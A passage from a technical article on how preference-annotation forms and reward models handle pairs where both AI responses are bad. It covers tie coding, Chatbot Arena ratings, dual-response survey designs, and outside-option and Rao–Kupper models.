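| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The model trained on SHP, a set of comparisons between Reddit posts, had the smallest margin but still beat the two models trained largely on safety data, which had much lower connectivity to the test responses. The four datasets differ in many other ways, so this result can't prove that connectivity was the cause. In simulations where the researchers controlled everything else, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

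A developer can lose connectivity without noticing by following the common practice of sampling several responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. In their paper on Best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, because middling responses hardly ever appear in a pair. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, picking the best of two responses gave a reward model up to 10% more accurate than picking the best of eight. On real prompts, the best of two eventually matched the best of eight but didn't beat it. Larger samples helped when labels were scarce, since they produce wider gaps between the paired responses, which are easier to learn.

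Both-bad pairs are riskiest when the dataset splits by difficulty, with the policy giving two good answers to easy prompts and two bad ones to hard prompts. If few prompts produce one of each, the reward model learns to rank answers within each group but gets little training signal for scoring a good answer to a hard prompt when one first appears.

### When the label is close to a coin toss

So far, the label on the bad pair has been right, but an annotator who sees no real difference between two bad responses may choose at random. In the arithmetic example, random labels raise the weight of "working" as often as they lower it, so their effects tend to cancel over many pairs.

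Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) work out the long-run effect in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They assume that annotators sometimes see a tie, that the chance of a tie is greatest when the true scores are close, and that an annotator who must choose anyway flips a coin. Each tie then gives each response half a win on average:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = P(A \text{ truly preferred}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{tie}).$$

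A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices ranks the responses correctly but underestimates the gap between their rewards. Suppose the true gap is 1 and annotators see a tie in 42% of cases, prefer A in 48% and prefer B in 11% (rounded). If coin flips decide the ties, A wins 68% of the time and the model learns a gap of 0.77. The same formula applies whether both responses are excellent or terrible.

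That distortion is fairly mild, but this assumes unlimited data and annotators who break ties at random. With one label per pair, chance imbalances remain, and a large network can fit them. People also don't usually break ties at random. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, for instance, a complete tie goes to the shorter response. Annotators with no such rule might favour the more confident answer, or the longer one. A consistent tie-breaker doesn't average out, so the model learns it as a preference, most clearly from the pairs in which nothing more important differed.

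Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, examined how reliable the labels on close pairs are. They sorted 512 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses, then had GPT-4 judge each pair twelve times. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half the pairs and agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40% of the pairs and agreed with the labels much less often. Reward models trained only on pairs with larger gaps performed better, despite having less data.

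Xie and colleagues want close pairs to count for more, which seems to conflict with this advice, but the two teams measure closeness differently. A label on a correct proof and a subtly faulty copy is very useful because the two are close in wording but far apart in quality. If two answers are equally useless, a label on them is worth little, though their wording may be very different. A reward model that can't yet detect the fault in the proof will give both pairs a small gap in score, so filtering by that gap would remove both. To keep the proof pair and drop the other, a developer needs separate evidence of quality, such as a rating or repeated votes.

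### "Both are bad" recorded as a tie

If the form has a neither option, the developer still has to decide what to do with those votes. A common choice is to treat them as ties and credit each side with half a win. Ameli and colleagues describe how Chatbot Arena's ranking does this, by adding half of the ties between two models to each one's wins. In terms of the loss, one such vote is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(-d),$$

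and its slope with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − ½. The slope is zero only when the two scores are equal, so every tie pulls them together.

Suppose A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and a voter rejects both answers. With a step size of 1, A's score falls by 0.23 and B's rises by 0.23, even though the voter called B's answer bad. A vote of "both are good" would have produced the same change, so A would have lost points for a good answer.

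When "both are bad" votes are coded as ties, stricter voting can shrink the gap between two models' ratings even if neither model changes. Chen and colleagues found that in 2024 the stronger model won a steady 66.5% of decisive votes while "both are bad" votes became more common. Suppose two models have that record and there are no other ties. If voters reject both models in 17% of votes, the fitted rating gap is 0.56. If voters become stricter and reject both in 31% of votes, the gap shrinks to 0.46. The weaker model then seems to be catching up, although the stronger one still wins 66.5% of decisive votes.

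Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether draws carry useful information about how models compare. They replayed three sets of Arena votes in order, about 160,000 in total, and used the ratings at each point to predict the next result. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. When they stopped updating the ratings after draws, predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference.

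Tang and colleagues found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts than on others and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but depended little on how close the two models' ratings were. They conclude that draws depend mainly on the prompt. However, they counted "both are bad" votes together with ordinary ties. Easy prompts presumably produce many pairs of good answers, so the pattern for both-bad votes alone could be quite different.

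More elaborate models give ties their own probability instead of splitting them into half-wins. In the version that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the chance of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}, \qquad \pi = e^{\text{score}},$$

where ν controls how common ties are. Ameli and colleagues found that one value of ν for all models fitted the Arena data poorly, with errors of more than 10% on ties. They let the value vary between pairings, which cut those errors about a hundredfold. But if the same constant is added to both scores, every term in the fraction grows by the same factor and the probability doesn't change. A model like this can predict accurately how often two chatbots will tie, but it still can't tell whether they tie because both succeed or because both fail.

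### Which scoring errors do the most damage?

A reward model that misjudges two bad responses may not do much harm if the policy soon stops producing either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Chasing the Tail*. They study the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which the trained policy produces each response in proportion to

$$\pi_0(y) \times e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where π₀(y) is the probability before training and β controls how far the policy may move. Because the reward is in an exponent, responses with high scores dominate the outcome.

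Their formula can be used to compare errors at the two ends of the scale. If the policy's responses are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and β is 0.05, a policy trained with a perfect reward model beats the original 95% of the time. Reversing the order of the best tenth of responses lowers the win rate to about 92%, while reversing the worst tenth leaves it the same as with a perfect reward model to several decimal places. Zhang and colleagues also find that ranking just the best tenth correctly gives a near-optimal result once training has moved the policy moderately far.

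Errors on both-bad pairs matter because "best" in this analysis means best among the responses the policy produces. If the policy gives sixteen wrong answers to a hard question, even the top-scoring ones are wrong, and how the reward model ranks them matters a lot.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's average reward to separate harmful reward errors from harmless ones. In the paper's simplified setting, training makes a response more likely only while its score is above that average, and the increase is faster for responses that are already common. If two bad responses both score below the average, getting their order wrong is usually harmless because neither gains probability. A common bad response with a middling score is dangerous because it can gain so much probability that training stalls before the policy finds a better but rarer answer.

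In the arithmetic example, the wrong answer with working (A) would be in that position after the first training step if the policy produced it often. Its score of 0.5 is higher than those of both alternatives. If the reward model had already learned a strong penalty for mistakes from other prompts, A and B would both score below the average, and a wrong label between them would hardly matter.

The proofs cover a much simpler policy than a language model, so Shang and colleagues checked whether the idea helps in practice. They trained four small language models with thirteen reward models each, and scored the reward models without penalizing ranking errors when the rejected response was below the average. This score usually predicted the benefit of training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that benefit never reached 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so where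 the errors fall on the scale explains only part of how useful a reward model is.

Low-quality responses can also be useful training data. In their Best-of-N paper, Pukdee and colleagues varied the number of low-, medium- and high-scoring responses in the pool they used to build preference pairs. When the reward model had to recognise harmful answers, extra low-scoring responses helped most and extra high-scoring ones hurt substantially. Extra high-scoring responses also hurt on school mathematics. Their explanation is that the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of the pool that lies between them in quality. A pool with many flawed but not dangerous answers therefore teaches the model to score acceptable answers well above dangerous ones.

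The low-scoring responses in these experiments scored low relative to the same policy's other answers, and were not necessarily unacceptable. The labels also all came from another reward model, so none were random guesses. A human annotator who has to choose between two equally harmful answers can't label as consistently.

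## What should the annotator be asked?

A well-designed annotation form can record that neither response was good enough without losing the ranking. Developers have three basic designs to choose from:

- *Forced choice.* The annotator picks the better response and does nothing else.
- *Neither option.* The annotator either picks the better response or presses a button that rejects both. The rejection replaces the choice.
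- *Choice plus verdicts.* The annotator always picks the better response, and also marks each response as acceptable or unacceptable.

If an annotator chooses between A and B and also judges whether each is acceptable, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of answers. Two are contradictory because the annotator prefers one response but accepts only the other, which leaves six.

| The annotator's view | Forced choice | Neither option | Choice plus verdicts |
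|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, both acceptable | A | A | A, both acceptable |
| A is better, only A acceptable | A | A | A, only A acceptable |
| A is better, neither acceptable | A | Neither | A, neither acceptable |
| B is better, both acceptable | B | B | B, both acceptable |
| B is better, only B acceptable | B | B | B, only B acceptable |
| B is better, neither acceptable | B | Neither | B, neither acceptable |

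Forced choice produces two different records for these six cases, the neither option produces three, and choice plus verdicts produces six. Only choice plus verdicts records which response the annotator preferred when both were unacceptable. In the Singapore example, it would record that the annotator preferred 10pm and found both answers unacceptable.

The neither option still improves on forced choice. If annotators use it whenever it applies, every chosen response in the remaining pairs is acceptable. But it doesn't record whether the rejected response was also acceptable, and it leaves both-bad pairs unranked. Chatbot Arena works this way, with a "tie" button added. If 170 of 1,000 pairs are both-bad, which is about the average rate Chen and colleagues found there, the neither option yields at most 830 rankings. Choice plus verdicts would yield 1,000 rankings and 2,000 verdicts.

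### Llama 2's safety label

Meta used choice plus verdicts in 2023, though only for safety. As *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on its chat models, explains, annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model and had to choose one. In the part of the work that dealt with safety, Meta also collected a label that put each pair into one of three categories:

- the chosen response was safe and the other was not (18% of the safety data);
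- both responses were safe (47%);
- both responses were unsafe (35%).

Either A or B can be the chosen response, so these three categories cover the same six cases as the table. The 35% is not a general rate of both-bad pairs, because the guidelines told annotators to focus on adversarial prompts, which are meant to provoke unsafe answers, and because two safe answers could still both be useless.

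Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it expected people to prefer safer responses. Such a choice is probably a mistake if the annotator was asked only which response was safer. If the question was about overall quality, the choice may reflect a real conflict between helpfulness and safety, since working instructions for a bomb answer the user's question and a refusal doesn't.

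Meta kept pairs with two unsafe responses in the training data for its safety reward model, with the annotators' rankings unchanged. It also added a term to the loss that used the safety labels themselves. Without that term, the reward model agreed with the annotators on 93.0% of test pairs with one safe response, 59.5% of pairs with two unsafe responses and 56.0% of pairs with two safe ones, where guessing would give 50%. The low agreement on the last two groups could reflect careless labels or a weak reward model. Still, the figures suggest that a developer who distrusts rankings of two bad responses should be about as wary of rankings of two good ones.

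### Why ratings don't replace the choice

A developer with helpfulness ratings like NVIDIA's could find the both-bad pairs by treating a 1 or 2 out of 5 as unacceptable. The ratings might also seem enough to rank the two responses, which would make the comparison unnecessary.

However, equal ratings give no order, and NVIDIA's annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of equally rated pairs. Some of this agreement could be chance. Three annotators choosing at random between the two "slightly better" options would all agree a quarter of the time. If five annotators did the same, at least three would always agree, and NVIDIA's procedure keeps the three votes that agree most. But Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that preferences inferred from ratings were comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry models.

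Ratings are especially coarse when both responses are unacceptable. If both have to score 1 or 2, their ratings can differ by at most one point. An answer with one useful sentence and a polite answer that is wrong about everything might both get a 1, even though most people could say which they prefer.

### Should the form allow a tie?

NVIDIA's designers left out a tie button partly to make annotators look harder at small differences, which they hoped would produce more robust preferences.

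Annotators had to explain each choice in writing, and some wrote that the two responses were equal even though the form had no tie option. In other ties, annotators probably disagreed on which response to choose, which would explain some of the 22% of samples whose votes averaged zero.

Meta compromised by requiring annotators to choose a response but letting them grade the choice as "negligibly better/unsure", the weakest of four levels. The grade was informative, since Meta's final safety reward model matched 94.3% of the "significantly better" labels on safety pairs but only 55.3% of the "negligibly better/unsure" ones. For the helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs, the figures were 80.7% and 54.7%. An "unsure" grade is particularly useful when both responses are bad, because it distinguishes pairs where one response is clearly less bad from pairs where the choice is close to a coin toss.

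### Where NVIDIA's guidelines collide

The button in both NVIDIA datasets reads "Neither response is valid". The guidelines give it two purposes. In one passage, it is for responses so bad that picking a winner is pointless, which makes it a refusal to compare. In another, annotators should press it "if neither response follows the instructions or provides a correct answer", which makes it an absolute judgment. The two purposes lead to different labels for the many pairs in which neither answer is correct but one is obviously better.

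The second passage is also ambiguous. It could cover only responses that fail on both counts, or any response that fails on at least one. The Singapore example favours the broader reading, since both responses give a time, as the user asked, but both times are wrong. However, the broader reading also covers many pairs that annotators are supposed to rank under other clauses.

| Pair | Clause for ranking it | Clause for pressing "neither" |
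|---|---|---|
| One answer is misleading, the other is wrong (2024) | The misleading answer is "better" | Neither gives a correct answer |
| Both miss some instructions to the same degree, but one has no other flaws (2024) | The one without other flaws is "better" | Neither follows the instructions |
| Two flawed answers about the Euro 2024 final (2025) | The one that names the right winner ranks higher | Neither is fully correct |
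| Helpfulness ratings of 2 and 1 (2025) | "Slightly better" or "better" | Both ratings are 2 or lower |

The guidelines reserve the button for "egregious issues", so it doesn't apply to mild cases. The first row of the table remains unclear, because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as egregious in the Singapore example, yet the guidelines still call for a ranking.

In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues improved the instructions by removing the clause behind the second row and tying the button to the ratings. But this change created the conflict in the last row, where three different buttons fit the same pair. The definition of a 2 makes this worse, because a response that is "still usable and helpful in a small way" is hard to reconcile with a pair so bad that ranking it is pointless. The team's prompt for an AI judge describes a 2 as "borderline unhelpful", while the human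 annotators read "slightly helpful".

The 2025 guidelines also require an annotator who chooses "neither" to begin their justification by stating that Response 1 "is as unhelpful as" Response 2. This is a relative judgment that the responses are tied, so an annotator who has just rated them 2 and 1 would have to contradict their own ratings.

These ambiguities can lead to lost data, because a single "neither" vote removed a sample from the 2025 dataset. If each annotator independently had a 10% chance of reading the rule loosely and voting "neither" on a given pair, the pair would be lost 27% of the time with three annotators and 41% with five.

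### A clearer rule

The fix is to separate the absolute judgment from the refusal to compare. Instructions for annotators could then be quite short:

1. Read each response on its own. Mark it acceptable if the user could rely on it for the main thing they asked and nothing else in it could do serious harm. Otherwise, mark it unacceptable.
2. Choose the better response, even if you marked both unacceptable. If you would be guessing, tick "unsure" as well.
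3. Skip the pair only if you can't judge it, for example because you can't read the language.

Under this rule, both Singapore answers are unacceptable, and the annotator picks one and probably ticks "unsure". The Euro 2024 answer that names England is unacceptable, but the one that names Spain is acceptable despite its wrong date and city, because the user asked who won. If one response is misleading and the other is plainly wrong, both may be unacceptable, but the annotator still records that the misleading one is better. A developer who wants a stricter standard can reword the first instruction without changing the second. Either way, the guidelines should include worked examples near the threshold, because annotators will disagree there.

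NVIDIA could have got most of this without adding a question. Under the 2025 rule, annotators may press "neither" only if they rated both responses 1 or 2, so the low ratings are already recorded. The button adds only that the annotator saw no point in ranking the pair, and an "unsure" box would record that without deleting the ranking.

### The same problem in consumer surveys

Market researchers dealt with this problem long before AI developers did. In *conjoint analysis*, they show people several products that differ in price and features, ask which one they would choose, and use the answers to estimate how much each feature matters. Many of these surveys include a "none" option, because real shoppers can leave without buying anything. *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) points out that a person who picks "none" gives no information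 about which product they liked most.

One remedy is a format called *dual response*, in which the person must first choose one of the products and can then reject them all. Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio*, a program for building such surveys, offers this as a standard setting, where people choose among A, B and C and then say whether they really would buy.

An annotation form could copy this by asking "Which response is better?" and then "Is that response acceptable?" If the better response is unacceptable, the worse one must be too, so the second question identifies every pair in which both are unacceptable, and the first still records which is better. The answers distinguish four cases instead of six, because they don't show whether the worse response is acceptable when the better one is.

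Forcing a choice might distort the answers. In two surveys, Brazell and colleagues found that adding or removing the "none" option made little systematic difference to the relative popularity of the products, and concluded that researchers can use dual response without systematically biasing their estimates. However, *Rejectable Choice Sets* (Parker and Schrift, 2011) argues that a "none" option can change which product people choose even if they never pick "none", because it makes them think about which products are acceptable as well as which is best. Until somebody tests this on annotators, it would be safer not to assume that choices made with a "neither" option are interchangeable with choices made without one.

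*Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people applied a budget limit when answering the second question but not the first, so they could prefer a product they didn't intend to buy. This fits the distinction between relative and absolute judgment, and it suggests that people may not apply their threshold until a question requires it. The paper also reports a 30% gain in efficiency over a standard single-question model, so roughly 77 respondents would give the precision of 100. Part of that gain may come from the new statistical model, since the researchers changed the model and the survey format together.

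### Pressing "neither" to avoid a hard choice

A neither option also offers a way out of work. Comparing two long, flawed answers takes effort, and one click ends the task.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, showed that people decline to choose even when the options are good. In one experiment, 190 students considered buying products such as a laptop or an answering machine. Some saw one attractive product, and others saw the same product next to a second that was about equally attractive. The share who put off the decision was 12 percent higher among those who saw both. Dhar attributes this to uncertainty about which option is better, and the effect shrank when people had practised making trade-offs beforehand. Training might help annotators in the same way.

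Brazell and colleagues found that people's use of "none" depended more on how unattractive the products were than on how hard it was to decide. This is compatible with Dhar's result, because both products in his experiment were attractive, so unattractiveness could not have been the reason for putting off the choice. A developer should probably expect most "neither" votes to be sincere and some to be a way of avoiding a hard choice. The wording of the button matters because an annotator who presses "Neither response is valid" for two decent answers has to make a false statement, whereas a shopper who says "none" makes no claim about the products.

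*The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014) gives an idea of how attractive an opt-out can be. The researchers asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes. Each patient answered nine questions with an opt-out and the same nine without one. About 21% opted out every time, and patients with less education opted out more often. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, and some of the 21% no doubt didn't want to join any programme, so the figure doesn't show how many patients opted out to avoid the effort of choosing.

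In 13 of the 18 different questions, the opt-out also took noticeably more choices from one programme than from the other. The same could happen in preference data. If annotators choose "neither" more often when one kind of response would have won, the remaining labelled pairs are no longer a fair sample.

In earlier research cited by Veldwijk and colleagues, people who were forced to choose but would rather have opted out tended to choose at random or take the safest, least extreme option. Dhar and Simonson reported in 2003 that forced choice favours such compromise options. In preference data, consistently favouring the blander of two bad answers would do more harm than choosing at random.

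With choice plus verdicts, an annotator can't skip the comparison by calling both responses unacceptable. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments*, a survey of health care workers, used dual response for this reason. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, a review of surveys about health screening, strongly recommends dual response.

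### Which question should come first?

The evidence on order is mixed. In the Dutch study, patients who saw the opt-out questions first opted out more often than those who began with forced choices. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that people learn from making forced choices, so dual response might give better data, although they didn't test it. Their suggestion favours asking for the comparison first.

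Dhar and Nowlis (2004), in *To buy or not to buy*, give a reason to start with the verdicts. They compared people who first decided whether to buy at all with people who saw "none" as one option among several. The first group was more likely to evaluate each product as a whole, and the good or bad features the products shared had more influence on whether they bought anything.

An annotator who first asks whether each answer is acceptable may therefore be more likely to catch a flaw that both share, such as the missing change of date in the Singapore answers.

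For both-bad pairs, it therefore seems better to ask for the verdicts first, showing one response at a time, and then require a choice. The main danger in the Dutch study, that an early opt-out encourages people to avoid comparing, is smaller if annotators must still compare the responses after giving their verdicts. But this reasoning relies on evidence from shoppers and patients who were deciding for themselves, while annotators judge on behalf of somebody else, usually for pay. A developer can check whether the order matters for annotators by randomizing it on a few hundred pairs and comparing the rates of "unacceptable" verdicts.

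### What the extra questions cost

Two yes-or-no questions add little work to a task like NVIDIA's. For the 2025 dataset, annotators rated each response on five scales, wrote 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness rating, and added 10 to 50 words about the preference. On a public site like Chatbot Arena, where visitors volunteer one click, two more questions could drive many of them away. Dual response adds only one question, so it may suit such a site better.

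Skipping questions whose answers follow from earlier ones saves little. If the comparison comes first, the form can omit the verdict on the worse response whenever the better one is unacceptable. At the rates in Llama 2's safety data, this would reduce the average from 3 questions to 2.65. If the verdicts come first, the form can omit the comparison whenever exactly one response is acceptable, which would reduce the average to 2.82.

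Both shortcuts also hide contradictions. An annotator who accepts only B but prefers A has made a mistake, misunderstood the guidelines or found a case the guidelines don't cover, and the developer would want to know which. For most paid annotation, saving 6% to 12% of clicks isn't worth losing that check.

The verdicts need more upkeep than the choices because thresholds can drift. A developer should date each verdict and regularly have annotators judge the same saved answers again.

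## How can a reward model learn that neither response is good enough?

A reward model can't learn from Bradley–Terry training how good a response must be to be acceptable, because one of the two responses always wins. The remedy is to add a third option that can beat both responses. Economists who study consumer choice call this an *outside option*, such as a shopper's choice to buy nothing. Here, an annotator chooses it by rejecting both responses.

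### A rejection that always scores zero

Rho and Lee build a reward model on this idea. They suppose that an annotator sees several responses to a prompt x and places some value on each. The value of response i is its quality Q_i plus a random error, since people aren't perfectly consistent. Rejecting everything is worth C(x) plus a random error of its own, where C(x) is the acceptability threshold for that prompt. The annotator picks whatever is worth most. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the usual assumption in this field, the chance of choosing response i is

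$$P(i) = \frac{e^{Q_i}}{e^{C(x)} + \sum_j e^{Q_j}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by e^C(x), and writing R_i for Q_i − C(x), gives

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, so rejecting everything has a fixed score of zero. A response with a positive score is above the threshold for its prompt, and one with a negative score is below it. The reward model learns R directly, so it doesn't have to estimate C(x) separately.

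The table compares two pairs with the same gap between their scores.

| Prediction | Scores −1 and −2 | Scores 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry: A over B | 73% | 73% |
| Outside option: A | 24% | 71% |
| Outside option: B | 9% | 26% |
| Outside option: neither | 67% | 4% |

Among annotators who do pick a response, about 73% pick A in both cases, so the new model keeps the Bradley–Terry ranking. But adding a constant to both scores now changes the prediction, so the share of "neither" votes determines the constant. Each response's score is the log of its probability of being chosen divided by the probability of "neither", or R_i = log(P(i)/P(neither)). A response that annotators choose twice as often as they choose "neither" has a score of log 2, or about 0.69.

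The formula can underestimate how often annotators will reject two responses that share a flaw. If a single response scores −1, the formula predicts that annotators will reject it 73% of the time. For two such responses, it predicts that they will reject both only 58% of the time, because it gives each response an independent random error and so a separate chance of pleasing the annotator. This makes sense for two different attempts, but a second copy of the same wrong answer shouldn't make rejection less likely. If annotators reject the two copies 73% of the time, the model can fit this only by lowering both scores from −1 to −1.69. Rho and Lee call the independence assumption a tolerable approximation, but it will tend to make the learned scores too low where responses often share flaws.

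Training also counts every "neither" vote as a rejection. If annotators also vote "neither" when they can't decide between two decent answers, the model will score decent answers too low. *DPO Unchained* (2025), a theoretical paper on preference training, distinguishes an annotator who can't compare two responses from one who finds both below the threshold. Developers who want to train on "neither" votes therefore need a button that means only that both responses are unacceptable.

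### What a "neither" vote changes

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's vote. For a "neither" vote on responses A and B, that is

$$L_{\text{neither}} = \log\left(1 + e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}\right).$$

The slope of this loss with respect to R_A is P(A), so with a step size of 1 each score falls by the probability that annotators would have chosen that response. If both scores start at 0, the vote lowers both by 0.33 and ranks neither response above the other.

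If response A's score starts at 1 and B's at 0, A's falls by 0.58 and B's by 0.21. The gap narrows because A's score was further from where a rejected response's score should be. Coding the same vote as a tie would have raised B's score, and the outside option avoids this error.

### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method with Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google. They first trained it on 10,000 positive film reviews, then gave it the openings of negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each. They used an existing sentiment classifier's score as the true quality of each continuation, from −1 (certainly negative) to 1 (certainly positive), and counted anything above 0 as acceptable.

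A program, not a person, labelled these pairs. It added random Gumbel errors to the two quality scores and to the outside option's score of 0, then recorded whichever came out highest. These errors made the labels so noisy that even two continuations with the worst possible score would have received a "neither" label only 58% of the time. Rho and Lee trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated labels.

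They then used it for best-of-N on 1,000 new prompts and counted *false acceptances*, cases where the reward model gave the winning response a positive score but the classifier gave it a negative one. These rose from 104 with a single draw to 210 with 32 draws, although the winners' average quality improved.

Both can happen because prompts differ in difficulty. On an easy prompt, more draws produce a better winner. On a hard one, they mostly produce more bad responses, any of which the reward model might overrate. Suppose the policy always gets the time in Singapore wrong and the reward model mistakenly gives 3% of those wrong answers a positive score. The chance that at least one wrong answer scores positive is 39% with 16 draws and 62% with 32. If good answers are rare but possible, this risk of choosing a bad answer grows with more draws at first, then shrinks as the draws become likely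 to include a good one.

### Raising the threshold as the draws add up

The remedy is to demand a higher score from the winner of a larger group. Rho and Lee set the required score in three steps:

1. They drew 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and kept the hard prompts, those where the share of positive scores was significantly below 5%. With 150 draws, that means at most one positive score.
2. They pooled the scores from the hard prompts and recorded F(r), the share of scores at or below r.
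3. For N draws, they chose the threshold τ_N that satisfies F(τ_N)^N = F(0).

The last equation sets the chance that all N responses stay below the threshold (left side) equal to the chance that one response stays below zero (right side). The risk of passing at least one response on a hard prompt is therefore the same for N draws as for one. If 0.5% of responses to hard prompts score above zero, the threshold for 32 draws is a score that only about one in 6,400 exceeds. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four draws to 0.60 for sixteen and 0.75 for 32.

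The full procedure draws 16 responses and stops if the best one passes the threshold for 16. Otherwise it draws 16 more and applies the threshold for 32. If nothing passes, the system can decline to answer or hand the question to a person. A faster variant keeps the threshold at zero and stops at the first group that contains a response with a positive score.

| Outcome | Best of 32 | Early stop, raised threshold | Early stop, zero threshold |
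|---|---|---|---|
| Bad response accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Bad response rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Good response accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Good response rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |

Each column adds up to 2,000, but Rho and Lee describe a test set of 1,000 prompts, so the counts are safer for comparing methods than for calculating rates per prompt.

The raised threshold cut false acceptances by 70%. Early stopping doesn't explain the improvement, since stopping early with a zero threshold gave slightly more false acceptances than standard best-of-N. Early stopping did reduce the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

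Rho and Lee describe the loss from raising the threshold as negligible because the mean quality of the responses fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But 548 of the 884 responses the system rejected were good. Rejecting that many good responses might be acceptable for a medical assistant, but it would be absurd for a writing tool.

The calibration also relies on the reward model to identify the hard prompts. If the reward model confidently overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, prompts that produce such answers will look easy and won't affect the threshold. Having people judge a sample of responses would catch this error.

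### Don't rebalance the "neither" votes

A developer who finds that most labels are "neither" might want to thin them out, as people often do when one category dominates a dataset. Here that would move the zero point. Let Q(i) be the original share of votes for response i, H(i) its share after rebalancing, and Q(0) and H(0) the same shares for "neither". Rho and Lee give the resulting score as

$$R'_i = R_i + \log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}.$$

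Suppose 60% of votes are "neither" and each response position gets 20%. If the developer removes "neither" votes until all three shares are equal, every score rises by log 3, or 1.1. A response with a true score of −1 then scores 0.1 and passes as acceptable. The ranking is unchanged, so a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal the mistake. If the developer removes all the "neither" votes, both scores can rise without limit, and zero no longer separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

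Rho and Lee conclude that developers must never rebalance, but their formula supports a milder conclusion, because a developer who recorded the original shares could subtract the 1.1 afterwards. Leaving the votes alone is still simpler, and their share is useful in itself. Rho and Lee recommend improving the policy when the share is very high, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough when it is very low.

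### What the film reviews leave open

The simulated labels came from the same formula that the reward model was fitting, so the experiment couldn't show how well the method works when annotators don't follow that formula. The threshold was also the same for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test one of the method's main attractions, its ability to learn a stricter standard for factual questions than for creative ones.

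Standard best-of-N used the same reward model as the other two procedures, so the experiment shows the value of raising the threshold, but not that training on "neither" votes is better than training an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and choosing a cut-off afterwards. The zero of a Bradley–Terry model's scores is arbitrary, and the offset may vary between prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the scores of Bradley–Terry models that rate one image at a time as absolute assessments, suitable for thresholds and filters, but a cut-off that works for portraits may still be wrong for landscapes. A developer who wants to use a cut-off needs some absolute judgments to choose it and should check it separately on different kinds of prompts.

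### Telling a tie from a double failure

Chatbot Arena voters can choose either response, "tie" or "both are bad", so a formula for their votes needs four outcomes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and output a score for each of 130 chatbots. Each score predicts how well a chatbot will handle the prompt before any of them has answered, so it rates the chatbot rather than a particular response.

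To ground the scores, they imagine a fictitious "bad" chatbot whose score is always zero. They call the result a *grounded Rao–Kupper model*, after two statisticians who published a formula for ties in 1967. Writing φ for e^score, and λ ≥ 1 for a number that controls how common ties are, the probabilities are

$$P(A) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \lambda\varphi_B + 1}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{\varphi_B}{\varphi_B + \lambda\varphi_A + 1},$$

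$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi_A + \varphi_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B) - P(\text{both bad}).$$

The paper's tie formula appears to contain an error because it omits B's probability of winning. The version here sets the probability of a tie to one minus the total probability of the other outcomes.

If λ is 1, the first three probabilities all have the denominator 1 + φ_A + φ_B and add up to 1. Ties then never happen, and the formula is Rho and Lee's outside-option model. With λ at 2, the two pairs from before give these predictions:

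| Outcome | Scores −1 and −2 | Scores 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 22% | 56% |
| B wins | 7% | 15% |
| Tie | 4% | 25% |
| Both bad | 67% | 4% |

Two strong chatbots often tie and rarely both fail, while the reverse is true of two weak ones. Davidson's formula for ties can't represent that difference.

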